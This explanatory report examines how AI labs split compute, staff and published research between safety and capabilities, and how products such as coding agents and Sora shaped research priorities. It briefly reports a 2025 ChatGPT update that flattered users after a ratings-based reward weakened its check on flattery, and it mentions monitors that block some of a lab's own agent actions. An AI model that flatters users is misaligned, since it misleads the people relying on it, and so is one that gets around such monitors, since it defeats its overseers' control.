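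Compute was Anthropic's largest operating expense, Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, citing the company's October 26, 2026 filing for its share offering. It cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, equal to nearly half the company's revenue of $11.6 billion. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. The company had spent $433 million in all of 2023.

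These totals put the 6% safety share at very roughly $23 million a week, or $1.2 billion a year. That estimate takes Anthropic's spending as $10 billion a quarter, or about $770 million a week, and assumes that half goes to R&D, a proportion borrowed from OpenAI. The real amount in mid-July was probably lower, because spending was rising through the quarter. Still, even a small percentage of Anthropic's research compute is a large amount of computing by almost any other standard. Since spending roughly quadruples each year, safety teams could get three times as many chips as a year earlier while their share fell.

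Estimates of how much Anthropic has promised to spend depend on which contracts they include. Forlini gives a total of $542 billion to $567 billion, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts it at roughly $800 billion. Forlini separately lists deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion and $125.2 billion in leases on data centers that partners will run for Anthropic. Adding these to Forlini's total gives about $800 billion, so they may well explain the difference.

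The filing also describes software that Anthropic spent years building to assign jobs to chips. The company uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and processors from Nvidia and AMD, spread across several cloud providers. The software in effect makes much of this hardware a shared pool, so the same chips could process customers' requests in the afternoon, when demand is high, and run experiments overnight.

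Even a perfect count of a lab's chips wouldn't show an outsider how much research the lab does. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers the compute each lab uses for R&D and inference, whoever owns the chips. That total is the right starting point, but dividing it by use requires records of the jobs themselves or some indirect method.

### What final training runs cost

One indirect method is to estimate what it cost to train the models a company has released and compare that with its total spending on R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026) did this in an Epoch AI article, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Epoch AI had earlier done the same for OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, including only about $500 million on the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5.

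That was one company in one year, but two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

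(By the rough estimate above, MiniMax's R&D compute for a whole year cost about as much as six weeks of Anthropic's safety research.)

Companies buy the compute for a model some months before releasing it, so Denain and Wu matched each period of spending with models released one quarter later. They counted pretraining and all later training, but counted a base model only once if the company had also released a fine-tuned version.

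They then converted each model's training from operations into dollars:

Chip-hours = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600)

Cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Chips lose time waiting for data or for each other, and a typical training run achieves well under half of peak speed.

An Nvidia H800 chip has a peak speed of 9.89×10^14 operations per second. At 25% utilization, it performs about 2.47×10^14 operations per second, or 8.9×10^17 an hour. Training a model that needs 3×10^24 operations therefore takes about 3.4 million chip-hours, which costs about $7.6 million at $2.25 per chip-hour.

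Denain and Wu did not know the real utilization or price, so they used ranges of 15% to 35% utilization for pretraining and fine-tuning, and $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The 25% and $2.25 above are the midpoints. The same model costs $3.6 million at 35% utilization and $1.50 per chip-hour, and $16.9 million at 15% and $3.00.

The cost of reinforcement learning is harder to estimate. For much of that stage the model is generating attempts, which uses the chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu give the utilization as 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. At 5%, the 3×10^24 operations in the example would cost about $38 million.

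They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from the likely ranges to see how these uncertainties combine, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. In each repetition they used one price and one utilization for all the models, because they think both depend mainly on the market and the period. An error in the price therefore affects every model in the same direction and doesn't average out.

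Denain and Wu describe the error bars on all three companies' shares as wide. For example, they estimate that training MiniMax's video model, Hailuo 02, probably cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. Even that is a lower bound, because they removed Hailuo from the training costs but couldn't remove its experiments from the R&D total. MiniMax's share may not differ from the other two companies' at all.

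Z.ai's R&D total includes fees to outside compute providers but not the cost of hardware the company owns, so the true total is higher and the share spent on final runs is probably somewhat lower.

All three figures are also shares of spending. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs. If a dollar spent on experiments bought half as many operations as a dollar spent on final training, final training's share at OpenAI would rise from 9.6% of spending to about 17.5% of operations, which is still a minority.

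It is fairly certain that most R&D compute goes to something other than training the models that customers use. It goes to experiments of various sizes, generating artificial training data, and models the company never releases. Training the models customers use takes about 10%, but scaling's share is larger than that, because many of the smaller runs are done to work out how to do the big one. The remaining 90% also includes safety experiments and tests of new architectures, and the method can't separate these uses.

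The differences may arise because a company behind the frontier can learn from others which ideas work, skip many experiments, and put more of its R&D compute into final training. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation, as does Anthropic's report that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu rightly decline to conclude much from three companies.

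OpenAI is the only frontier lab of the three, and its figure is two years old. If its compute spending has tripled each year, as Josh You estimates, its budget is about nine times what it was then, and it may also divide that budget differently.

### What counts as capability research

Anthropic had to decide what counted as safety. In a November LessWrong post, *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) instead wanted a definition of capability work that a law or voluntary agreement could use to slow AI down by restricting the compute spent on that work.

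A definition of capability work used to limit compute has to meet three requirements. Large cuts to the compute spent on capability work must slow AI progress substantially. This must remain true when companies rearrange or relabel their work to escape the limit. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how to classify a given project, even if they disagree about how much it contributes to progress.

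The simplest way to meet all three is to count everything an AI company does as capability work. Westover and Sheffield looked for a narrower definition so that companies could improve safety with the compute they are barred from using on capabilities. Companies could also keep serving outside customers, which spreads the power that AI gives and the knowledge of what it can do. If auditors found the narrower definition too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping the exemptions for some safety work and product development.

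The definition of capability research is meant to err on the side of including harmless projects rather than missing ones that speed up AI. How it classifies work that uses hardly any compute is a low priority. This keeps an auditor's job manageable, but it could matter for architecture research, because a new design may first look promising in small runs that such a rule would mostly leave out. The larger runs needed to confirm that the design works at scale would count.

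Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published the same day, draw the line in a similar place. For them, capability compute is compute with any positive effect on capabilities, even if the work also improves safety. It includes experiments on algorithms and data, making or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company in support of any of these. They admit that there are many borderline cases. Applied to some common kinds of work, their categories and Anthropic's give these results:

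| Work | Anthropic's July count | Dean and Larsen |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability research with little use in building models | Safety | Non-capabilities R&D |
| Training that makes a model both safer and more useful | Not safety | Capabilities R&D |
| Classifiers that screen users' requests | Left out | Safeguard classifiers |
| Answering customers | Outside R&D | Serving customers |

Monitoring a lab's own agents is harder to classify. Anthropic's monitors checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about 0.002% of them, according to IT之家. Their purpose is safety, but good monitors also allow a lab to hand more of its research to agents, which speeds the research up. Under a strict reading of "any positive effect", even this monitoring might count as capability work.

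Both schemes count mixed work as capabilities research. This suits an agreement to slow AI down, where the danger is that companies will pass off capabilities research as something else. It is less suitable for measuring how much a lab does for safety, because a lab that put all its effort into making useful models more honest could end up with a safety share near zero. Reporting mixed work separately would help, since readers could then add it to either side.

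### Audited disclosures

Anthropic produced its own figures on its compute use. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that every frontier lab regularly report how it uses its compute and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland wrote it for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favors pacing AI development.

He argues that almost any rule on AI development short of switching the chips off will need such reports. Suppose a rule makes labs wait before they use a new model for their own research. A lab could break the rule by running the model on chips that nobody is watching, so an auditor has to know what all the chips are doing. The auditor must check both that the visible compute went where the company claims and that there is no hidden compute.

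Lifland's other main argument is about rules that only delay training runs. During a delay, researchers can keep finding better methods, which go unused until the next run is allowed. He calls this a "software overhang" and fears that capability will jump suddenly when the delay ends, or that the methods will be stolen before then. The Epoch AI estimates give this some support, because if final runs take only about a tenth of R&D compute, delaying them leaves most research free to continue. Limits on all capability compute would restrict that research too. Lifland says he has medium confidence in these arguments.

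Dean and Larsen describe how the disclosures could work. The company would log the chip-hours, chip type and time of every job. For research jobs, it would also record the owner, the code and data, and any agents or other jobs that the job started. For inference, it would record which model ran, for which account, and whether the output was later used in training.

Next, the company converts the chip-hours into a common unit such as H100 equivalents and classifies the jobs, some with AI and the rest by hand. It also estimates how much of its hardware was idle, including spare chips, broken ones, and new racks not yet in use. Without that estimate, an auditor couldn't tell whether the jobs in the log accounted for all the compute.

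The result would look something like the following. Dean and Larsen made up these percentages as an illustration, and the figures do not describe Anthropic or any other real company.

| Use of compute | Illustrative share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the data later used in training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% |
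| Idle | 7% |

In this example, R&D uses 68% of all compute. Non-capabilities R&D is 4% of all compute, or 5.9% of R&D compute, and a company could truthfully publish either number. If it also counted its safeguard classifiers, it could say that 8% of its compute went to safety and safeguards.

The company would then publish the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, its estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 of the projects it had classed as non-capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the compute in that category were misclassified, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project, compared with about 26% if a hundredth were. A reader or auditor would still have to recognize from the project's description that it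 was misclassified.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their numbers somewhere that misreporting carries a penalty. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires of large developers, and moving later to financial disclosures or a dedicated law. They think a chief executive who could be liable for the numbers would have the company check them carefully before publishing them.

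The last step is verification by a third-party auditor. Some errors would be honest, since two careful people may classify the same project differently. But a limit on capability research would also give companies a strong reason to describe borderline work favorably, and Dean and Larsen note that this can distort the figures without anyone lying outright. Executives might also deceive the auditor, or staff might deceive the executives. The auditor could also miss compute that a company uses through someone else, because it may never enter the company's own log.

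For these reasons, Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version could verify a slowdown. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to evade the rules. If that means 6% of a company's compute, auditors could easily confirm that capability research had fallen from 64% to 20%, but not that safety research had risen from 3% to 6%, because that three-point increase is smaller than the error.

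## What publications and staff numbers show

Labs have not opened their compute records to auditors, so outsiders have to rely mainly on the research that labs publish and the people they employ. Several groups have counted publications or staff. Their counts separate safety research from everything else, but none separates new architectures from other capability research.

### Finke's count of research output

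Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure safety's share of published research. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 posts from Anthropic's blog since 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023.

Finke had one of Google's Gemini models estimate from each title how likely the piece was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety estimate to yes or no, so a title rated 60% likely to be about safety counted fully and one rated 40% didn't count. To find the trend at each lab, he assumed that safety's share changes gradually and fitted connected straight line segments to the yes-or-no labels, with 90% confidence intervals.

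The share of posts about safety fell steadily at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. Anthropic's decline surprised Finke most. He concluded that its reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its output around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank OpenAI and Anthropic equally. But he said Anthropic may still be doing as much safety research as before, while its capability teams, such as the one behind Claude Code, have more to announce.

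The samples are small. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, so relabelling one post changes a category's share for that year by about 17 percentage points. The labs' confidence intervals overlap or nearly do. Titles also leave out much of what the posts contain, and a post about training a model to follow instructions could reasonably go in either category.

Finke thought the biggest flaw in his count was that it gave every item equal weight, so a two-year interpretability project counted the same as a two-week experiment. Companies also choose their blog posts for a wide audience, whereas DeepMind's index includes routine papers, so he thought DeepMind's share more closely reflected how its researchers spent their time.

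When Finke reposted the study on a discussion forum, a reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which his program had not searched. That omission alone could have produced the decline. Suppose Anthropic published 10 safety posts and 10 others in one year, all on its main site. The next year it published 10 safety posts and 20 others there, plus 15 safety posts on the alignment blog. Finke's method would show safety's share falling from 50% to 33%, when it had actually risen to 56%. He agreed that he would need to do a second version.

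Another commenter objected that DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to Gemini, which makes safety look like a smaller part of its work than it would at a lab that only built language models. The commenter also doubted that public data could answer the question at all, because the relevant figure is safety's share of research on frontier language models, and labs publish little of that research. Finke asked whether labs would at least publish the successful results about six months later. The reply was that frontier labs rarely share anything that improves their best models, though many still publish safety work, including some that is commercially useful.

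### Other counts of papers

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a much larger sample of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, they classified 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability, including 383 from the companies.

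Credit for each paper was divided among its authors' institutions, so that no company got full credit for joint work. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half a paper. By this count, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

The 16% is not a good estimate of the share at a typical frontier lab, because Google and DeepMind, which the study combines, account for 969 of the companies' 1,527 papers after the adjustment, and Microsoft for another 369. OpenAI has 64 and Anthropic 62, together about 8% of the total. Strauss and colleagues also define safety broadly, including research on bias, privacy and making models more reliable, much of which would fall outside a study of catastrophic risk.

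Within this broad category, the companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. In a keyword search, only 4% of their papers dealt with areas where deployed models can do harm, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. After the adjustment for authorship, only six company papers covered a group of topics that included persuasion, flattery and addictive design. The search would miss papers that use other words, but the share would still be small unless it missed most of the relevant papers.

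The companies' papers average 78 citations each, against 22 for the universities' papers. But a single paper can greatly change a company's total. The database had no citations for OpenAI's main paper on instruction training, which has about 13,000, while all the OpenAI work it did cover had 17,709. Those 13,000 citations count toward safety research only if instruction training is safety research, which has long been disputed.

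*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a 2024 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, uses a narrower definition that covers work meant to make AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. It counts 61 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Another version of the same report counts 80 over the same period. Since one organization's totals differ by 19 papers, a difference of a few papers between two labs means very little.

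A more recent count appears in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, has experts grade nine AI companies. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, had listed company research up to July 2025 that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment. The institute extended the list to the end of May 2026.

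| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 2 | 13 | 0 |
| 2024 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| January–May 2026 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 46 | 28 | 40 | 9 |

Alibaba has four entries, and xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have none.

Anthropic's output on this list nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, the same years in which Finke found its safety share falling. DeepMind's output fell from 13 to 9 while its safety share rose slightly. Output and share moved in opposite directions at both labs, so a reader can't infer one from the other. The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because Anthropic may have increased its other posts even faster than its safety research, and DeepMind may have cut back on safety papers less than on the rest.

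The institute doesn't count model cards, the reports that labs publish with new models, so it misses the many dangerous-capability test results that appear in them. OpenAI told the institute that it had launched its own alignment blog in December, so anyone who repeats Finke's study will have to search that blog as well as Anthropic's.

### What labs leave unpublished

Secrecy usually makes safety's share of publications too high. Imagine a lab that finishes 10 safety projects and 90 others in a year, then publishes 8 of the safety projects and 9 of the others. Safety is 10% of its research but 47% of its publications. The general relationship is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the number of safety projects for each project of another kind:

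Published odds = true odds × (fraction of safety projects published ÷ fraction of other projects published)

In the example, the true odds of a project being about safety are 10 to 90, or about 0.11. The lab publishes 80% of its safety projects and 10% of the rest, a ratio of eight. Multiplying the true odds by eight gives published odds of about 0.89, so safety makes up 47% of the published projects.

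The formula can also be used to estimate the safety share of a lab's projects from the safety share of its papers. If 16% of a lab's papers are about safety and it publishes safety projects five times as readily as other work, safety makes up only about 4% of its projects. If it publishes both equally readily, the share is 16%. Nobody outside a lab knows the ratio of its two publication rates, and it probably varies between labs.

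Changes in how much a lab publishes can also create a trend in safety's published share. Strauss and colleagues found signs that publishing fell across the field between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind may be holding papers back for competitive reasons, and that it has changed from a pure research lab into one with a major product. If the imaginary lab cut its other publications from 9 to 4 and changed nothing else, safety's published share would rise from 47% to 67%.

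Growing secrecy about capabilities may explain some of the rise that Finke found at OpenAI and DeepMind. It can't explain Anthropic's decline, because it would have pushed Anthropic's share up. The missing blog and an increase in product-related posts are better explanations, unless the decline is real.

DeepMind's scientific papers have the opposite effect, because the lab can publish them freely without helping a rival build a better chatbot.

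A count of safety papers, like the one in the *AI Safety Index*, doesn't depend on how much capability research a lab hides. But it is a minimum, because it misses unpublished safety work. Labs have good reasons to withhold some of this work. For example, a full description of how a classifier recognizes dangerous questions about pathogens would help people get past it. Strauss and colleagues also suspect that companies avoid publishing findings that could hurt sales or attract regulators.

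Labs may differ in how much research they withhold. Finke wrote that safety researchers he knows at DeepMind seem to have more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish. He didn't say how many people told him this, but if it is generally true, DeepMind's 40 papers understate its safety research more than Anthropic's 46 do.

### Who counts as safety staff

Staff numbers avoid some of these problems because they include researchers who never publish. The Future of Life Institute surveys AI companies on how many technical staff work on teams devoted mainly to safety research, such as interpretability, dangerous-capability testing, and methods for supervising models more capable than their supervisors. It asks companies to include only researchers and research engineers, convert the total to full-time positions, count each person once under their main team, and distinguish immediate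 product safety from longer-term research.

This definition is sensible, but few companies have used it. In the *AI Safety Index* of July 2025, xAI (now SpaceXAI) reported four people. Three combined longer-term research with building safeguards, and the fourth worked on product safety, including preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). OpenAI said it had several safety teams but gave no number, and the Chinese developer Zhipu called the information confidential.

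Zhipu, by then renamed Z.ai, did answer in the December 2025 edition, giving a figure of 20 to 30. In 2026 it said "10+". The December figure included the team that trains models after pretraining, while the later one covered a "Safety Center" that works on jailbreaks, classifiers and similar product safeguards, so the lower number doesn't necessarily mean that anyone left. Z.ai also has no papers on the institute's list, probably because its safety staff work mainly on its products.

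OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their safety teams in the 2026 survey but still gave no staff numbers. After three surveys, the institute has figures for two companies with small safety teams, but none for the labs that publish the most safety research.

Only outside estimates exist for those labs. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column from March, says investment in safety roles looks like a "rounding error" beside the money spent on making AI more powerful. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, lists roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. It puts about 200 of them at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which would leave around 170 at Anthropic and DeepMind together.

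As Mentat points out, the tally doesn't define a safety role, and alignment researchers, people who attack models to find weaknesses, content moderators and policy staff do very different jobs. The total of 11,000 is also a poor base for judging a research portfolio, because it includes salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. If half the employees were researchers or engineers, including all the safety staff, about 7% of technical staff would work on safety.

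Counts of safety staff depend heavily on how narrowly safety work is defined. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety there remained. The figure of 200 for OpenAI is more than twelve times as large. The company has hired many people since 2024, but Kokotajlo also counted only people concerned with much more capable future systems, whereas the larger figure may include people who protect current products.

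Secrecy can bias a staff count in either direction. An outsider who relies on job titles and public profiles will undercount safety staff by missing those who work inside a general training team. A company reporting on itself can include teams that others would call product development, as Z.ai did in December. It can also leave the question blank if the answer would be embarrassing, although OpenAI and Anthropic may have other reasons for not answering.

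Anthropic reported that safety work used 6% of its research compute during one week in July. The share of its researchers who work on safety may well be larger, because safety work tends to need fewer chips.

The labs' size and research methods are changing quickly. According to Mentat, OpenAI was reported in March to be planning to nearly double its workforce during 2026, which would mean it needed close to 400 safety staff to keep the same proportion. AI now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development tasks, so a team's output depends partly on how many agents it can run.

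## How products shape research priorities

A lab's products partly explain how much research it does on each subject, which counts of papers and staff can only estimate. Revenue from products funds research, and their use provides data and tests for it. Products also compete with research for chips and impose deadlines on it.

### Money, chips, data and deadlines

Anthropic is the clearest case of revenue paying for research. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. Its operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash after compute and other running costs. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion on hand, so customers have probably paid for most of what it has spent so far.

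Over the next few years, Anthropic will have to sell much more to cover its contracts for computing capacity, whatever its researchers would most like to study. Tully counts $630 billion in these contracts, about 70% of which ($441 billion) Anthropic can't cancel. That is more than six years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026.

Demand for products can also take computing capacity away from research. When OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, so many people used it that the company ran short of capacity. Altman later said in an interview that OpenAI had borrowed some from research and slowed down other features. This is probably true, since he had little to gain by admitting it, but he didn't say how much capacity research lost or for how long.

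People who use a lab's products supply training data and can reveal problems that the lab's own tests miss. Both happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and users found that it praised almost anything they wrote. The company withdrew the update within days. It explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another reward that had kept flattery in check. Its usual tests had not shown the problem, and OpenAI promised to test for flattery before future releases.

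Labs often set deadlines in response to competitors. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and in early December Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. He told staff that the company would delay other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, told reporters that the code red had helped but hadn't determined the release date. This is plausible, because nobody can train a frontier model in ten days, so the code red could have affected only the last stage of the work.

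Repeated deadlines probably matter more than any single one. In *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report reprinted in The Irish Times, a former OpenAI employee described a "crazy, cut-throat race" among companies that want the best model every quarter. A two-year project that might produce nothing until the end is hard to defend in a company like that.

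### Google's merger and the focus on Gemini

Until 2023 Google had two large AI labs. Google Brain, based in California, had invented the transformer and worked closely with Google's product teams. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, was more independent and was best known for its work on the game of Go and protein structure. Each lab was training its own large language models.

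OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within weeks, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In April 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that the company's two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, would merge under Demis Hassabis. He said a single team backed by Google's computing power would make faster progress. The merged lab's first big project became Gemini.

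Google kept moving product work into DeepMind. In April 2024 it transferred the remaining model-building teams from its research division, and that October it added the team behind the Gemini app. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had begun holding back some papers on generative AI for six months, and that staff were competing for data and chips as Gemini took priority. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to research and published hundreds of papers a year.

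Google might have merged the labs even without a rival chatbot, because training frontier models was becoming too expensive to do twice. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's research division, has since said that he wrote a memo calling it foolish to split people and chips among separate projects. But the cost of training doesn't explain why a research lab took over a consumer app or began delaying papers. Products did change research at Google, though the size of the change is hard to judge. Hassabis estimated that half of DeepMind's effort goes to innovation, but he didn't give a figure for 2022 to compare it with.

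### Meta's reorganization and LeCun's departure

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, founded Meta's research lab, FAIR, in 2013. FAIR did open-ended research and published most of it. In February 2023 Mark Zuckerberg set up a separate group to build generative AI into Meta's products, and this group took over Llama, the company's family of language models.

Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025. Two months later, Zuckerberg moved FAIR and the product teams into the new Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang. Meta had just bought nearly half of Wang's data-labelling company. Wang then created a small group called TBD Lab to train the largest models. In October, Meta cut about 600 jobs from the wider organization, including FAIR, but none from TBD Lab. LeCun announced in November that he was leaving to start a company based on an architecture he prefers to language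 models.

Zuckerberg said the aim was to build "personal superintelligence" for everyone. Wang told staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. LeCun told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Zuckerberg had pressed the generative AI group to move faster, and that it had responded by choosing safe, proven ideas over newer ones. LeCun isn't neutral, since his new company depends on investors believing that Meta made the wrong bet, but his account matches which teams lost people.

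The job cuts are good evidence that Meta moved its priorities from open-ended research to the next large model, but weaker evidence that products caused the shift. A disappointing model prompted the reorganization, and Meta could pay for its models with advertising revenue without having to sell them. LeCun had also been saying for years that language models wouldn't reach human-level intelligence, so he might have left any lab that invested so heavily in them, even one with no products.

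### OpenAI's moves between ChatGPT, video and coding

OpenAI shifted its focus to ChatGPT in late 2025, then to coding and business customers in March 2026.

Ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers apply to senior executives for computing "credits". Several people close to the company said that those working on anything other than language models were often refused credits or given too few to test whether an idea worked. The teams behind the video model Sora and the image model DALL-E felt neglected.

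Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account, saying that long-term, foundational research still took "the majority of our compute and investment". If he meant all of OpenAI's compute, that is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that serving customers took about half of it in 2025, which left only about half for all research. If he meant research compute, he and the employees could both be right. Chen described the long-term goal as an automated researcher, which OpenAI is building out of language models, so researchers working on something other than language models could lose chips even if long-term research as a whole did not.

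The dispute over Jerry Tworek shows how hard it is to separate commercial from scientific motives. Tworek, who had led work on reasoning models, wanted to study continual learning, in which a model keeps learning without forgetting what it already knows. People close to him told the Financial Times that the leadership refused his requests for more compute and staff, and he left in January 2026. But people familiar with the dispute said that Pachocki, the chief scientist, disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought the existing architecture more promising, so he might have made the same decision without commercial pressure.

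The second change became public in March. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business* quoted Simo telling employees, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests." Over the next few months, OpenAI cut back several products. The dates below come from Fortune, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) and *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026), and Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*.

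| Date | Product | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Advertising in ChatGPT | Delayed it, but was testing ads by March |
| March 2026 | Sora app, website and developer access | Announced that it would close all three |
| March 2026 | Video generation in ChatGPT | Decided not to support it |
| March 2026 | Shopping in ChatGPT | Moved toward product browsing and away from handling purchases |
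| July 2026 | Atlas web browser | Retired it and merged Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app |

Sora is the most informative example because it was both a product and a line of research. The app launched in September 2025 and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT. When OpenAI closed it, the company told CNN that it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs, and that the research team would continue simulating the physical world to help develop robots.

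OpenAI's video app cost about $1 million a day while its users fell from around a million to about 500,000, according to Wall Street Journal findings reported in The Decoder. At the lower number, OpenAI was spending about $2 per user per day, or $60 a month, three times the price of a ChatGPT Plus subscription. OpenAI closed the app and canceled training runs for new video models. Tangermann's *Slopped Out* relates the Journal's finding that executives mainly wanted the chips for coding and business products built on their next model, code-named Spud, and that neither the bills nor the copyright disputes were the main motive.

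Brockman gave a technical reason in the interview covered by The Decoder, saying that Sora was "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models. He told Big Technology that a company can hardly sustain two separate kinds of model while high customer demand keeps compute limited.

Sora is the best evidence among these cases that products changed research, because a specific piece of research stopped and the company's and reporters' accounts largely agree. OpenAI still does video research, but on a smaller scale and for a different purpose.

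Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, told the Financial Times that OpenAI's real advantage is now the habits of its hundreds of millions of users, not the quality of its models. If she is right, the company could fall slightly behind for a few months without losing many users, and could do more long-term research than its managers seem to think. Business customers who buy coding tools may be less loyal.

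### Coding agents as product and research tool

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop. To fix a bug, it searches the project's files, writes a change, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, until the tests pass or it stops without a fix. Each step calls the model again, so a single request can use far more compute than a chat answer.

Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, after its own engineers used an early version, and OpenAI followed with its Codex agent that May. By December, Anthropic said Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. The success of Anthropic's coding tools was a large part of why OpenAI changed direction in March 2026. When Heath (2026) visited OpenAI that month, Codex was at the center of the company's plans, partly because its leaders had realized that coding agents were becoming useful for much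 more than coding.

Labs can use the agents they sell for their own AI research. To compare two mixtures of training data, a researcher has to write code that prepares the data, start the training runs, restart the ones that crash, and plot the results. An agent that does this sort of work for a bank's software department can also do it for the lab. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development tasks in August 2026.

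Coding also suits reinforcement learning, because a program's tests can score each attempt automatically. Customers' sessions can supply realistic tasks and show which of the agent's changes people kept. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking people with personal accounts, including Claude Code users, to let it train new models on their sessions. It left out companies on commercial terms, so it gets less data from many of its best-paying customers.

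Coding is an unusually easy choice for a research manager because the same improvement raises sales and speeds up the lab's own work, which was never true of video. Customers' coding agents still compete for chips with the agents running the lab's experiments.

Agents could also shift research toward questions whose answers are easy to score. An agent can test fifty versions of attention overnight and rank them by prediction error, but it would have more trouble ranking explanations of why a model lied. This shift would favor capability research over much of safety research, though there is little sign of it at Anthropic. On the more likely reading of the company's July figures, safety made up about twice as large a share of AI-driven research as it did of research compute overall.

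Labs have reasons besides sales to work on coding agents. In July 2023, almost two years before it released the Codex agent, OpenAI announced that it wanted to build an automated alignment researcher. A lab with that goal would have worked on coding even without customers. Sales probably expanded the work, sped it up, and gave managers a reason to take chips from other projects.

### The business plan in Anthropic's filing

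Anthropic explicitly connected automated research to sales in the prospectus it filed in October 2026. Mowshowitz reports that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement, or using Claude to build the next Claude. Anthropic told investors that its business would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this.

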